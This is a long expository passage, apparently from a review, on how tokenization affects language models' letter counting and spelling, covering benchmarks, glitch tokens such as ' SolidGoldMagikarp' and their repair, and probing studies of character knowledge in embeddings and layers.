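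The lack of correlation for counting is equally open to interpretation. Shorter tokens leave the model less to memorize but more to add up, and these effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero. The correlation would also be zero if receiving tokens instead of letters made every word equally hard to count, because it reflects only differences between words. So the result shows that splitting words more finely doesn't help much within the range that ordinary tokenizers produce, but not how the same model would do with single letters.

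Two smaller findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that tokenization determines which words a model gets wrong. Uzan and Pinter found almost no overlap between different models' errors in counting a single letter, so the models did not share a set of hard words. Their errors in finding a letter's last position did overlap, except for GPT-4o's. Mixing uppercase and lowercase letters, which usually breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, had a measurable but not catastrophic effect, and it improved results for some models and tasks.

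### Separating the letters

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You varied the tokens while keeping the task the same. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings made up of two letters, such as a and b, and asked how often one of them occurred. The tokenizer splits an unbroken string into tokens of roughly two to four letters. If spaces or commas separate the letters, each letter gets its own token, though the tokenizer often attaches the space or comma to it. When each letter is in quotation marks, with commas in between, it becomes a token with nothing attached.

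In one test of each format, the model answered at once. In the other, it followed detailed instructions to go through the string and write down the running count at every step. The table gives the percentage of strings in which the model counted the letter a correctly, out of 1,000 strings for each range of lengths.

| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, in steps | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, in steps |
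|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For the shorter strings, separating the letters completely adds 21 percentage points to accuracy if the model answers at once. Writing out the steps adds 16 points if the string stays unbroken. Doing both adds 67 points. The written steps give the model enough passes to count one letter at a time, but it can only use them properly if it can tell where one letter ends and the next begins.

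This result only partly supports the interface view, under which the failures should mostly disappear once the format changes. They do for short strings when the model can also write out its steps. But when GPT-4o mini had to answer immediately, it was wrong about half the time even when every letter was separated. Hidden letters can't explain those errors, which are consistent with theoretical work on how transformers count, in which counting remains difficult even when each item is a single token.

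On the longer unbroken strings, writing out the steps lowered accuracy to 2.0%, below the 3 to 4% that Zhang, Cao and You estimate for random guessing. This is possible because every wrong count of these strings was too low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model misses letters inside a token such as "abaa", and in a long string it has many chances to do so. With fully separated letters, most wrong counts were only one to three too low.

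The researchers repeated the stepwise test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It counted the a's in short unbroken strings correctly 86.3% of the time, nearly twice as often as GPT-4o mini, and separating the letters raised its accuracy only to between 90.6% and 94.9%. The format mattered much more for strings of 30 to 40 letters, where accuracy was 50.6% for unbroken strings and 91.4% when commas and spaces separated the letters. This better model had evidently learned to identify the letters within its tokens fairly well, but its errors still added up over a long string. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokenizer, so Zhang and colleagues had to assume that it splits these strings roughly as open tokenizers do.

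They also unexpectedly found that GPT-4o mini counted rare letters more accurately than common ones, even when each letter was a separate token. In strings of 80 to 100 fully separated letters, it was right 61.6% of the time for z and 51.9% for e. The difference showed up with several letters. They suggest that the embedding of a common letter carries more unrelated information (the letter a is also a word), which interferes when attention has to find matching letters, but they acknowledge that this explanation is a guess.

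Uzan and Pinter argue that this way of testing makes the formats hard to compare, because inserted characters make the input longer and unlike ordinary text. Models did better on the separated strings despite these changes, which weakens the objection. However, a list of quoted letters might help for another reason, since it resembles lists in program code and may prompt the model to count more carefully.

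A bigger problem is that results on these strings may not apply equally to words. "Strawberry" appears in many texts, some of which spell it out, but a particular run of fifteen a's and b's has almost certainly never appeared anywhere, so the model can't recall a spelling of the whole string. It also has to count to seven or so, while counting a letter in a word seldom means going past three. Zhang's experiment shows how much tokenization can hurt counting when the model has little stored knowledge to compensate. The effect should be smaller for familiar words.

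### Why researchers disagree about tokenization

According to *CharBench*, earlier papers disagreed about whether tokenization was crucial. Zhang, Cao and You were among those who thought it was. Xu and Ma, in *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2025), a paper on counting problems about words, and Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), thought it was not.

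Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 words. All eight had trouble with letters that appear more than once in a word, which the researchers conclude is a general limitation of language models. *CharBench* found the same problem with seventeen times as many strings and confirmed their finding that longer words cause more errors.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Zhang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the letters the same, so they measured how much a model would gain from receiving single letters. Fu's group and Uzan and Pinter kept the existing tokens and looked for the features that make one word harder than another. Tokenization can make all words much harder for a model and still explain very little of why some are harder than others.

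The test materials also matter. Fu's group used real words, whose spellings a model may know, while Zhang's used strings that no model could have memorized. This difference doesn't explain all the results, because Xu and Ma also inserted characters to force the letters into separate tokens and still concluded that tokenization was insignificant.

The trouble with repeated letters is also weaker evidence against tokenization than it seems. It looks like a problem with counting, but it could just as well be a gap in what the model knows about each token. Suppose a model has learned which letters a token contains but not how many times each one occurs. For GPT-4's three tokens, it would then credit "str" with one r, "aw" with none and "berry" with one:

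1 + 0 + 1 = 2

That is the well-known wrong answer, even though the addition is correct. The same model would make no mistakes on words in which every letter is different and would fail on double letters, as Fu and colleagues found. This example doesn't prove that any model works this way. But a model with this gap would make many of the same errors as a model that can't count, so researchers can't distinguish the two by accuracy scores alone. They are more likely to do so by studying the numbers inside models.

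### Frequent words and a wider range of tasks

Edman, Schmid and Fraser published CUTE in 2024 to measure how well language models understand their tokens. Its spelling and character-manipulation tasks test a broader range of skills than letter counting does. It mostly uses frequent words that are single tokens. Uzan and Pinter point out that this choice was deliberate and makes CUTE unsuitable for comparing different ways of splitting a word into tokens.

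CUTE is a good test of stored knowledge because a model can know the spelling of a single-token word only from training. Models have had the most opportunity to learn the spelling of frequent words, so a model that fails on them is unlikely to do better on rare words. A model that succeeds on frequent words may still fail on the rest of the vocabulary.

The other benchmarks that *CharBench* reviews are narrower. LMentry, from 2023, mainly covers the first or last letter of a word, which a model could learn without knowing the letters in between. Chai and colleagues tested models on the structure of tokens with about 300 words, enough to show a weakness but too few to separate the effects of word length, frequency and tokenization.

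### Spelling the word before answering

The usual remedy is to have the model write the word out one letter at a time or run a short program. Uzan and Pinter accept that both help, but ruled them out to study the weakness itself. A program solves the problem completely because it works on characters rather than tokens.

Spelling out works less reliably because the model still has to produce the letters from what it knows about its tokens. If it writes "journadism", it will then count the letters of the wrong word. Zhang's unbroken strings are an extreme case of this weakness. The model had to break up unfamiliar tokens as it counted, and the written steps helped little or made results worse. The model should seldom misspell a common word, since it has probably seen the spelling many times.

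The spelling must also come before the answer. In the Inc conversation and the "seventeen" video, the letters were available to count, but ChatGPT had already given a number and kept to it. The instructions in Zhang's experiment avoided this by requiring a running count at every step and the final number last.

None of the seven models in *CharBench* is newer than 2024, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, though it dates from April 2026, tested small models of the same generation. Their scores therefore don't measure the best systems of late 2026, many of which write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. The public errors of 2026 do show that a company can own a capable model and still sell a product that miscounts. According to the OpenAI employee, voice mode could have used a stronger model than GPT-Live-1 but didn't. That fits the interface view's claim that models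 often fail because they answer immediately by default. But this explanation doesn't help users, who can't see which model is answering or whether it has checked the letters.

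## Glitch tokens and their causes

Glitch tokens are tokens that a language model fails to repeat when asked. It may write a different word, break off or change the subject. By contrast, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" can still repeat the word, define it and use it in a recipe. The best-known glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model.

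### Strings that ChatGPT could not repeat

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, working at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, were studying how GPT models arrange their tokens. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. They kept finding the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had no visible connection with the clusters (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Many of these tokens were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

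The researchers found no explanation through a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat the strings.

| String | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | ChatGPT | distribute |
| " TheNitromeFan" | ChatGPT | 182 |
| " guiActiveUn" | ChatGPT | reception |
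| " guiActiveUn" | davinci-instruct-beta | You are a banana. |
| "StreamerBot" | davinci-instruct-beta | You're a jerk. |
| "oreAndOnline" | davinci-instruct-beta | N-E-S-T-A-R-D |

More often, ChatGPT stopped after the opening quotation mark. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), points out that this would happen if the model had produced its end-of-text marker instead of the string.

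The wrong answers were surprisingly regular. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a Twitter thread from February 2023, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 answered "distribute" very reliably, while text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse". One contributor used such answers to work out which models shared a common ancestor. Noise would be unlikely to produce near-synonyms in related models, so these answers suggest that the token's embedding had some fixed, accidental meaning that the models inherited.

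To find more of these tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that davinci-instruct-beta had failed to repeat. ChatGPT failed on 374. In 241 of these cases, they judged it "merely confused". For example, it repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", both sensible guesses at the word the fragment came from. The other 133 or so led to stalling, unrelated words or abuse.

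### Usernames, shop pages and game logs

SolidGoldMagikarp is a username named after a fish in the Pokémon games. A commenter under the original post found it on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a list that also included TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and other strings that Rumbelow and Watkins had tested. The names belong to members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, traces another glitch token to davidjl123, probably the forum's most active member, who had posted there 163,477 times.

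Other strings look like fragments of web pages and software. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" probably comes from an online shop's code, and " attRot" is an obscure variable in the game Kerbal Space Program.

ChatGPT answered "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and, for a while, "406" for " Smartstocks". These two wrong answers may come from r/counting, a forum whose members post little except numbers. If so, the model had seen these tokens at least occasionally in training, next to numbers, and had learned nothing else about them.

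### How a token misses its training

Developers build the vocabulary first, usually from a smaller sample of text. A username that is common enough in that sample becomes a single token. Developers then assemble the training text, often from other sources and with stricter filters. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that Reddit threads, shop pages and game logs may have been left out at this stage. The token then stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears in the training text.

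A commenter under their post explained how this affects the model, and later research largely supports the explanation. Training adjusts a row of the embedding table only when its token appears in the input, so the row for an absent token stays close to its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily reduces unused parameters.

Something different happens where the model produces its output. There it has a second table, also with one row per token. To score token *i* as the next token, it multiplies that token's row, *e*ᵢ, by the list of numbers from the last layer, *h*, and adds up the products. After each prediction, training changes the row by

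Δeᵢ = −η · (pᵢ − yᵢ) · h

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the token was the correct one and 0 if not, and η is a small step size. When an ordinary token is correct, the bracket is negative and the row moves towards *h*, so the token will score higher in similar places. An absent token is never correct. Its bracket is always positive, and every update pushes its row away from *h* and lowers its score.

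Such a token therefore causes two separate problems. When a user types " SolidGoldMagikarp", the tokenizer still produces the token's number, and the model looks up an embedding that means nothing in particular. Even if the model could work out the meaning from context, training has also taught it never to output that token. A request to repeat the string runs into both problems. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embedding table for input and output, so the training updates that discourage the model from outputting the token also distort its input embedding.

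Byte-pair encoding also creates rarely used tokens because it keeps every intermediate token in the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer built " TheNitromeFan" (number 42,090) by merging " TheNitrome" (number 42,089) with "Fan". It repeats that merge whenever "Fan" follows, so the shorter token can appear only in text that contains "TheNitrome" without "Fan" after it.

### A question that changes with one space

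Nitrome is a real video game company, so a user could easily type "TheNitrome" by accidentally leaving out a space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry. When the space was included, the tokenizer split the company's name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a sensible answer about a game studio.

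Quotation marks can have the same effect. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* asked ChatGPT to repeat the string 'rawdownload' in quotation marks and got "LL". Without the marks, ChatGPT repeated it correctly. After a quotation mark the string is one token, number 30905, while after a space it becomes two common tokens, " raw" and "download".

In both pairs, the model and the meaning of the question stay the same, and a reader would barely notice the difference, so the tokens probably cause the different answers. The commenter raised another possibility, that quotation marks make a model treat a string separately from its context. The reply was that the token explanation holds up over large numbers of prompts, but that quotation marks might also contribute.

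### Finding neglected tokens in the parameters

OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, soon after the first post. GPT-4 was still misreading " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" in June, according to Willison. Finding such tokens by hand is slow, and few developers publish the token counts that would show which ones were missing from their training text.

The parameters themselves contain the evidence. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use the fact that training pushes the output rows of all absent tokens in much the same way, so that these rows end up pointing in a similar direction. They start with tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders or the byte values that never occur in UTF-8 text, and average their output rows to get a reference, *u*. For every other token they then calculate

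distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

The distance is 0 if the token's row points the same way as the reference and 1 if the two are at right angles. A small distance marks the token as suspect. If the model has a separate input table, Land and Bartolo use a simpler test and treat a token as suspect if its input row is unusually short.

They then test the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious, using prompts that set up a repetitive pattern in which a normal token would be very likely to come next. They count a token as confirmed if the model's probability for it stays below 1% on every prompt. They check the method on OLMo, an open model with published training data, and find that their measures closely track how often each token occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When they test OLMo's whole vocabulary, they confirm 191 tokens, about nine in ten of which were already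 on the 2% shortlist.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia, 6.7 billion | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7, 7 billion | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
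| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Pythia and OLMo, the most informative pair, are about the same size and share a tokenizer built from a dataset called the Pile. Pythia trained on the Pile and has 14 confirmed glitch tokens, while OLMo trained on other text and has 178. GPT-J likewise uses GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model whose vocabulary first included it. Since the models in each pair have the same tokens, this is strong evidence that glitch tokens are caused by a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

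Mismatch can't explain every difference in the table. The smaller Gemma model has four times as many confirmed tokens as the larger one, though the two share a vocabulary. The Qwen figure is probably too low, because 83% of the shortlisted tokens failed the test, and more are likely to lie just beyond the 2% cutoff.

Another way to find glitch tokens is to look for those that make the model uncertain. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) asks a model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of its prediction, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. Starting from one token, the program estimates the entropy for that token's 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. The method makes no assumption about what a neglected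 embedding looks like. On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it tested were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found, but the next 1,000 added only 368.

### Why the counts differ a hundredfold

Wu's group counts a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. Li and colleagues use a much broader definition. They tested seven models on every token in their vocabularies, 182,517 tokens across three tokenizers, and asked the models to repeat each one, spell it with hyphens and give its length. In their method section, they classify a token as a glitch token if a model fails any one of these tasks, but in their introduction they attribute the classification to the repetition task alone. They report 7,895 glitch tokens, 4.3% of the total.

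Three of the researchers then sorted the tokens and the bad answers by hand. In GPT-4, about 48% of the glitch tokens consisted entirely of punctuation and other non-letters, and another 35% mixed these with letters, as program code does. In the Llama 2 models, more than 40% contained characters outside basic English text, such as the "é" in "réalis". The bad answers included small spelling mistakes, repetitions of the question, random characters, unrelated words and refusals.

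Many of these failures have little to do with tokens being rare in training. When GPT-4 declined to repeat "retard", it was following its rules on offensive language. Llama 2 turned the German word "wurden" into "werden", though both words are common. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the tokens in three widely used datasets of instructions and chats. Tokens that common are unlikely to have been missing from training.

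Comparing models also suggests that missing training data is not the only cause of glitch tokens. The versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters share a tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data, yet they had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. The rest must depend on what each model happened to learn.

The widest count so far comes from Tang, Qi and colleagues in *GlitchPatch* (October 2026). They tested every token in ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 from 2026, on the same three tasks and required exact answers. Depending on the model, between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary failed at least one task. They also report how the number changes without the harder tasks, so their definitions can be compared with Land and Bartolo's.

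| Definition of a glitch token | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2% shortlist and never above 1% probability (Land and Bartolo) | 556 | 462 | 53 |
| Model fails to repeat it (Tang and colleagues) | 11,733 | 10,049 | 3,058 |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 13,488 | 4,400 |
| Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 | 15,878 | 6,240 |

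The two groups tested slightly different releases (Tang's group used Llama 3.1 and an earlier Mistral), but each model's vocabulary is the same size in both releases. For Mistral, the widest definition gives almost 120 times as many glitch tokens as the narrowest. The gap is very large even for plain repetition, partly because Tang's group tested every token and accepted only exact copies. If a model repeated "bsite" as "website", they would count "bsite" as a glitch token.

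Tang and colleagues defend the counting task by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so failures must have something to do with the particular token. They may be right, but models also misspell and miscount ordinary words, so a failure doesn't show that a token lacked training. Land and Bartolo's range, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary, is the better estimate of how many tokens are untrained. The 12 to 20% figure is the share of tokens that a model can't reliably copy, spell or measure, which is a broader category.

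By that broader measure, newer models have improved slowly. Qwen3.8 has 5% fewer failing tokens than Qwen3.6 at the same model and vocabulary sizes. Evidence about the leading commercial models is more limited because outsiders can't inspect their parameters. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, citing two LessWrong posts and a user's bug report about ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly, though the repetition could have other causes.

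### Repair by cutting the string differently

If the problem is a single undertrained token, a model should do better when it receives the same string as several familiar tokens. The simplest way to split the string is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It repaired 37% of the glitch tokens, but almost 10% of the normal tokens stopped working, and the total number of failures rose. The tokenizer had also needed the deleted rules to build normal tokens. Without "rastructure", for example, it could no longer build "Infrastructure", so it split the word into three pieces that the model handled badly.

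*GlitchPatch* replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has run, without changing the merge rules or the model's parameters. For each glitch token, a program looks for ways to build the same string from normal tokens and ranks them by how reliably the model handles those tokens. It tests up to eight on the model and adds the best one to a table of replacements if that one also passes a separate set of questions. Whenever a token in the table appears in the input, the program substitutes its replacement.

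In one example, a model mistook "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the name had a space in the middle. With the replacement, the model answered correctly without the space. The method repaired 85% of the glitch tokens across the ten models. Longer tokens that can be split in many ways were the easiest to repair. In Qwen3.8, 5% of the glitch tokens stayed broken because they were single bytes or other short units with no alternative split. The method can't make normal tokens worse because the table doesn't list them.

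The method does almost as well when judged only on repetition, repairing 82% of tokens. This suggests that its success is not only due to shorter pieces making any string easier to spell and count, whether or not its token had been neglected. The results come from a single team, which plans to release its code on publication.

The success of such a small change supports the interface view. The underlying fault is confined to a few rows in the embedding table. GlitchEdit, an earlier method from Tang's group, repaired 58% of the glitch tokens by blending their embeddings with those of normal neighbours. How strange the replies were depended on the model's other training. The strangest came mainly from davinci-instruct-beta, while ChatGPT usually stalled or substituted a word for the same tokens. This difference weakens the interpretation of one commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post, who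 took the original replies as a glimpse of something alien beneath a human-like surface because nobody responds to an unknown written symbol with a line about a world of madness.

One result fits the perception view better. Tang and colleagues also replaced each glitch token with its single characters or bytes, which should reveal the spelling completely. This repaired only 32 to 36% of the tokens in three models under the usual limit on added length, and 48 to 54% without the limit, compared with 85 to 89% for the chosen pieces. A human reader would find an unfamiliar name plainest when it is spelled out in letters, but these models do better with chunks that were common in their training data.

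The repair is also less complete outside the three tasks. The researchers sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and tested whether the models could answer questions about what the token named, copy the string, or complete it as a name in program code. The repair raised accuracy from 45% to 68%. A better split lets the model use what it has learned about the pieces, but if the training text left out r/counting, the model still won't know who davidjl123 was.

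## What models store about the letters inside tokens

Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model that miscounts letters hasn't stored the spelling or makes a mistake at a later step. To find out, researchers look at the numbers inside the model, starting with the embedding table.

### What a probe can show

Researchers usually study what models store about letters with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from a model's internal numbers. To build a probe for the letter r, they take the embeddings of several thousand tokens, label each token by whether it contains an r, and train the probe to predict the label. They don't change the language model itself. They then test the probe on other tokens. If it predicts well, the embeddings must contain some information about r's, because they are the probe's only input.

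This inference needs two precautions. Researchers train a probe on random numbers to see how well it does without information about the token. They also keep close relatives of the training words out of the test, since a probe that has learned about "dog" may get "dogs" right just because the two embeddings are similar.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it, just as a record of outdoor temperatures contains information about the time of day even if nobody uses it to tell the time. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether its answer changes. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be there in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

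### Letters in the embedding table

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet. Half the tokens in each of the training and test sets contained the letter, and all forms of a word went into the same set. They scored the probes with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Probes trained on random embeddings scored about 50.

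GPT-J's embeddings scored 93.7 and GPT-2's scored 84.3. GloVe, an older set of word embeddings based on which words appear together, scored 67.6. A multilingual model scored between 76 and 81 on tokens in the Latin, Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari alphabets. So models learn about the letters inside tokens without being shown them, and the larger models in this comparison learned more.

These probes only had to detect whether a letter occurs, not how often, so a model could pass this test and still count only two r's in "strawberry".

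Recovering a whole spelling is harder. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to spell a token letter by letter from its embedding. They tested it on 1,000 tokens it had not seen, first with no restriction on the training tokens, then after removing those with similar embeddings or the same dictionary form as a test token. The table gives the percentage of tokens it spelled perfectly.

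| Source of the embeddings | No tokens removed | Relatives removed | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

Roughly half of the probe's success therefore depended on related tokens in the training set. Even without them, the probe did far better than it did with random numbers, from which it spelled no token correctly.

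The 17% score is low partly because of the probe's own limits. Itzhak and Levy also tried the probe on CharacterBERT, a model that computes each word's embedding from its letters. With relatives removed, it spelled only 12.9% of whole words, against 9.9% for a RoBERTa model that never receives letters. The probe evidently misses much of the spelling information in CharacterBERT's embeddings.

However, embeddings can store spelling in a form the probe can read. When the two researchers trained a set of embeddings specifically for spelling, a new probe spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens. They then trained one RoBERTa model starting from these embeddings and another starting from random ones. From step 1,000 of about 16,000 onward, the two models' prediction errors never differed by more than 0.01.

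The head start brought no lasting benefit, which suggests that ordinary training leaves spelling half learned because models can predict most text well without it. But this experiment measured the average error on Wikipedia, where few words depend on knowing the letters of another word. An improvement at spelling or wordplay could easily be too small to notice in that average.

### Where the spelling comes from

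Some of the information comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned to recognize adverbs has also learned something about the letter y. To measure this effect, Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical categories alone. These probes scored 52 or 61, depending on how the researchers obtained the categories, so grammar explains only a small part of GPT-J's 93.7.

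Models may also learn a token's letters from text that spells words out, such as "t h e" for "the". If this were the main source, common tokens should be the easiest to probe, but in GPT-J they were slightly harder than rare ones. Alphabetical word lists should mainly teach first letters, but the probes found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, a difference too small for lists to be the main source.

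The two researchers favor the explanation that models learn letters because tokenizers split related strings in so many ways. GPT-J's tokenizer has " dictionary" as one token, but splits the word into "d" and "ictionary" when no space precedes it. The plural becomes " diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". The researchers estimate that a long word like this one occurs in more than 200 different tokenizations, counting misspellings and inflected forms. A model could learn separately that each of these means roughly the same thing, but learning the letters would cover all of them, including misspellings that were not in its training data.

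To test this idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some words randomly recut. Without recutting, the letter probes scored 63.2. Recutting 5% of words raised the score to 66.0, but recutting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared less often. The gain is small, and the researchers did not repeat the test on a full language model. Still, the result suggests that the duplicates in an untidy vocabulary, which make a model learn "apple" eleven times, also help it learn to spell.

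*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) extends this work to language models trained on altered text and with chosen tokenizers. It separates the sources of letter knowledge that depend on tokenization from those that do not.

### Spelling from the first letter to the last

Later layers of a model may add to or rearrange the information in an embedding. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tracked information about letters through all the layers of four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used only single tokens, because in a word split into "token" and "s", the second piece would reveal the last letter. Each token had at least five letters, all lower-case.

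The researchers showed each model a few words spelled with spaces between the letters, then gave it a token to spell the same way. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its 19,724 test tokens correctly, but Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.86% of its 6,130. The tokens came from each model's own vocabulary, so the two tests were not quite the same. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in design and training data, though they did not vary either one.

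All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy then fell with each position but stayed above 70% through the fifth letter. Leaving out one letter puts all the later ones in the wrong position, which may explain part of this decline.

Hiraoka and Inui next trained probes to read the first five letters, one position at a time, from the embeddings. In the three models other than Amber, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time and did worse at each later position. They did much worse on Amber, even for the first letter. The researchers conclude that embeddings do not fully encode a token's letters. This is compatible with GPT-J's high scores, because an embedding can encode that a token contains a k without encoding where the k is. The researchers used a flexible probe because a simple linear one, which only multiplies each number in the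 embedding by a weight and adds up the results, could not extract the letters.

They then looked at the layers while a model was spelling. Suppose it has written "t o" and must produce the k of "token". At each layer, the probe predicts the k from the numbers at the position of the o. Its accuracy is fairly high in the early layers, then falls, then rises sharply at a point the researchers call the breakthrough. In LLaMA3-8B this comes about 45% of the way through the network, near the fourteenth of its 32 layers. In three of the four models, the breakthrough layer is also where the letters attend most strongly to the token being spelled.

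High accuracy in the last few layers is expected, because those layers prepare the next output, which is the letter. The layer where the breakthrough occurs is more informative. Hiraoka and Inui interpret it as the point where the model reconstructs letters that the embedding did not fully contain. But they probed the position of the letter being written, not the position of the token being spelled, so the letters could already be available at the token's position and the middle layers could just copy them from there. The peak in attention fits both explanations.

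Switching off the 100 most influential neurons (single units in the network) for each letter position in LLaMA3-8B reduced spelling accuracy only modestly for the first two letters and more for the later ones. The model therefore uses these neurons to spell and depends on them more for later letters.

Forward spelling seems to be a routine in which the model produces each letter in a separate pass and can refer to the letters it has already written. The model has neither advantage when it is asked only for the fourth letter. This helps explain why models that can spell a word often fail to name the letter at a given position, as *CharBench* also found. Hiraoka and Inui expect models to have the same trouble with spelling backwards or inserting letters, but their experiments cover only forward spelling.

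### How early layers join tokens into words

Much of the computation in a model's early layers assembles words from their tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 receives as two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens to make nonsense words. A probe that read the last token's activations in the model's middle layers could tell real words from nonsense words with 89% accuracy, compared with 61% when it read the second-to-last token. The model apparently identifies a word when it processes the final token.

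The team also split words that normally form one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the model's vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. By the fifteenth layer, the closest row was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. For misspelled words, the closest row was the correct spelling's about 40% of the time.

Words that have no token of their own need another test because they have no single embedding to compare against. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt in place of a token, and told the model to repeat the word. The model wrote out the full word 64% of the time when the hidden state came from layers five to seven. For 23% of the words, it failed with hidden states from every layer.

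The model joins the pieces of a split word in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the pieces before it. The feedforward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of the model's stored knowledge, then supply the representation of the whole word. When the researchers blocked the feedforward updates that carried the word, the share of split words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Blocking the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

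The model also relies on the joined word to answer questions. When country names were split in two, it named the capitals correctly 88% of the time. Blocking random updates reduced this to 74%, and blocking the updates that carried the country's name reduced it to 41%. For most words, then, a model that receives fragments soon works with something close to the whole word.

When a word is split into several tokens, the model's representation at the last one seems to lose information about which tokens made up the word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. They trained linear probes to identify the token at each position and the tokens before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in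 the early layers at the last token of a long word or a name, but not at other tokens.

This could make letters harder to reach, because the numbers at "astern" come to represent a direction on a map instead of a string of six letters. The letters are still reachable, since the earlier pieces of the word keep their token information and a linear probe can miss what a more flexible one would find. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to list the words in a model's inner vocabulary, with little success. For Llama 2, their method found under 2% of the multi-token words in the sample.

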